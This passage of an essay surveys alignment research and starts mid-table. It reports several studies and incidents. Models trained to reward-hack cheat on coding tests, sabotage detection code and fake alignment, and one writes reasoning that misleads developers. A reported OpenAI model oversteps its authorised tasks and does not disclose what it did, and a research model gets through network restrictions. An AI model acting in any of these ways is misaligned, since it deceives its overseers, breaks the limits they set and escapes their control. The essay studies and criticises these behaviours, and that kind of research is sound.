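| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are good. The Reagan forecast has the right direction but misses nearly all of the change. The New York forecast has the wrong direction, which Wang and colleagues can't yet explain. They also tried several multiples and reported the best result, which a forecaster couldn't do before seeing the outcome.

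The largest test comes from Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*. They wrote more than 5,000 questions of the form "If we fine-tune this model on this dataset, will it become clearly more deceptive?" The questions covered 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to find the answers.

Forecasters were scored partly on how well they ranked cases. The ranking score is the probability that a forecaster gave a higher chance of increased misbehaviour to a random case in which it did increase than to a random case in which it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading AI models that read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models that tried to forecast their own behaviour scored 0.448. The best method scored 0.801. It had an AI system read the dataset and rate how strongly the data encouraged misbehaviour,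 then used a simple statistical formula to combine the ratings with how often each kind of misbehaviour had increased in earlier runs. The formula relied mostly on how strongly the data encouraged misbehaviour in general, rather than the particular kind being forecast.

A second score shows how much uncertainty remained. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the misbehaviour increased and 0 if it didn't. It increased in about 22% of the test cases. Someone who knew only this and answered 22% every time would score

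0.22 × 0.78² + 0.78 × 0.22² ≈ 0.17

The best method scored 0.134, which removes a little over a fifth of that error.

The test was hard because the five models were stronger than any the formula had learned from, and the datasets were new too. The formula therefore worked beyond the cases it had learned from, but it still needed those cases to make its predictions. Chen and colleagues measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions and studied only fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, so they can't say whether their method would work for reinforcement learning. When they used the method's ratings to remove bad examples from real training data, models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

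### Cheating on coding tests

Reinforcement learning can lead to reward hacking, in which a system earns the reward without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a program may make the tests pass while leaving the program broken.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a model that learned to cheat like this also began to misbehave in other ways. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. It learned to cheat, as they intended. At about the same time, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Ordinary safety training made it behave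 well in conversations but not in tasks where it acted as an agent.

The researchers then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It kept cheating, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The controls in the insecure-code study suggest an explanation: if a model learns bad character from acts that count as wrong, permission should prevent most of that learning, as the educational framing did. Researchers found this explanation only after the first surprising result, but it has since helped them find a remedy for a different kind of training. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a similar method that cut emergent misalignment in another OpenAI model from about 20% to about 3%, although the right prompts could still bring much of it back.

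The spread from cheating to other misbehaviour may not be reliable. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce it with open models. Their models consistently learned to cheat. Some tests then revealed severe misalignment, but the rates were neither high nor consistent across all the tests. When the researchers added a penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour, the model still cheated but, unexpectedly, wrote in its reasoning that it was really solving the problem. A developer who judged that model's aims by its reasoning would have been misled.

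*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports another attempt, in which models trained only with reinforcement learning learned to cheat but did not become egregiously misaligned. So researchers can forecast that a model will learn to cheat if cheating is easy and rewarded, but not yet which models will go on to sabotage their work.

### Stories about AI

Pretraining text contains a lot about AI, including descriptions of films in which it turns on its makers. In early 2025 Alex Turner warned that such text might teach models to behave the same way, and called this self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The models differed only in the material about AI in their training text. The extra documents about AI made up about 1%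 of the text.

The researchers then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between a safe action and a misaligned one, such as making a successor AI secretly loyal to the model. Some of the situations were similar to ones described in the extra documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions like those in the extra documents | Other questions |
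|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI that behaves badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI that behaves well | 9% | 6% |

The second column of results is the better test, because the training data included thousands of documents for each question in the first. The fall from 40% to 6% shows that the models had learned more than the answers to particular questions. All four models then went through the same training in how to be a good assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about good AI chose misaligned actions 9% of the time on the first set of questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

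This is some of the best evidence that developers can steer what a model favours. The researchers changed E, and the model's choices moved in the direction they intended, as expected from Turner's hypothesis. Unexpectedly, the model that had read about bad AI did better than the ordinary one after the later training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to remove in later training, but they proposed this explanation only after seeing the result. The good documents also gave no protection against emergent misalignment when researchers later fine-tuned the models on harmful data.

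The questions were about what an AI assistant would do, so the models may have learned only to predict that a fictional assistant behaves well. If a system acts by predicting what an assistant would do, it is unclear how much this differs from valuing good behaviour. To test this, researchers would have to give the models real opportunities to misbehave, but models this small can't do much with such opportunities.

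### Training a character

Companies also train their assistants to have particular traits, such as curiosity. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a method for this in *Open Character Training*. They described each character in about ten statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model answered questions in that character, and they trained a smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. They then had the smaller model write about itself and talk to itself, and trained it on the resulting text. They did this with three open models and 11 characters, including one that loved all living beings and one that disguised bad advice as help.

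The researchers looked at the models' choices because they didn't want to rely on what the models claimed about themselves. They gave each model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which it had picked. Another AI system read the answer and judged which trait the model had chosen. Thousands of these choices let the researchers rank about 150 traits by how strongly each model preferred them. The three models' rankings correlated at 0.44 on average before training, and at 0.87 after training in the same character.

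In the notation used for people, three different versions of G given the same E ended up with similar preferences. That makes the outcome reliable and steerable, at least for these characters. It is less clear that the outcome could be forecast, because the researchers revised their descriptions after seeing how early models turned out. The method also worked for the malicious character, so whether steering leads to good values depends on who is doing it. Most of the traits concern manner. A model can gently or sarcastically refuse to help someone buy steroids, and its tone is little evidence of what it would do with access to a company's bank account.

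### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it said it had shelved the release because of internal test results. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks without checking first, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users about its work.

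The model was also less prone to "model laziness", which means giving up before a task is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was hard to find a balance between an agent that stays within its limits and one that keeps going when it meets an obstacle. One guess is that training that rewarded finished tasks may have also rewarded ignoring limits that stood in the way, much as training on CoinRun rewarded running to the right. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause, but any explanation it finds will come after the unexpected behavior rather than having predicted it.

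OpenAI succeeded in making the model more persistent, but too much else went wrong to call this successful steering. OpenAI found the problem in testing before release, but only after training, and a company that could have forecast the result would presumably have trained the model differently. It is hard to judge how serious the failures were, because the public accounts rely mostly on one Wall Street Journal report and give no figures for how often the model overstepped. They also describe only what the model did, so it is unclear whether it favoured finishing tasks over obeying limits or misjudged what it had permission to do.

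The decision came days after another incident. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline during training got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI said the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

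### Advantages and handicaps compared with parents

Developers can run experiments on AI models that no parent could run on a child. Tice and colleagues trained the same model four times on different texts. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated a training process with only chance differences between runs, and could return to an earlier stage when the result was bad. Researchers who study human values have had to rely on twins, or on the rare case in which children could be randomly assigned to an orphanage or foster care.

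Developers can also look inside the network, but what they see depends on how they trained it. Researchers often test their tools on models they have deliberately given an odd habit. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the training method and the source of the data strongly affected how easily such tools could detect the habit. Mixing the habit into a model's normal later training, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise, may make it harder to find than adding it at the end. Li and colleagues took a direction associated with misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. When they removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, that model became more misaligned. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) proposes using such tools on the data before training, to find out what a model would learn from it and block the unwanted parts.

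Innate signals such as pain, comfort and the pleasure of company give a child some protection that a language model lacks. A student who spends a week copying insecure code still has those signals, while a model in fine-tuning gets only the 6,000 examples. The model learned about kindness from the writing of people who had innate signals, but it has nothing built in that keeps rewarding kindness when the new data pushes the other way. This may be one reason why so little training can change a model so broadly, though nobody has tested the idea by giving a model something like those signals.

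In one respect, growing up is also a smaller change than an AI's move from training to use. The dogs and people an adult meets are much like the ones in the home where she grew up. An AI agent may go from practice tasks to real computer systems, where it can do things that training never allowed. Developers try to make the practice tasks harder to cheat on. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model by the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes an AI agent assigned to look for ways to cheat in the developers' coding tasks. The developers fixed what it found and ran it again until it found nothing more. This removes the ways to cheat that this agent could find, but a more capable model trained on the same tasks might find others.
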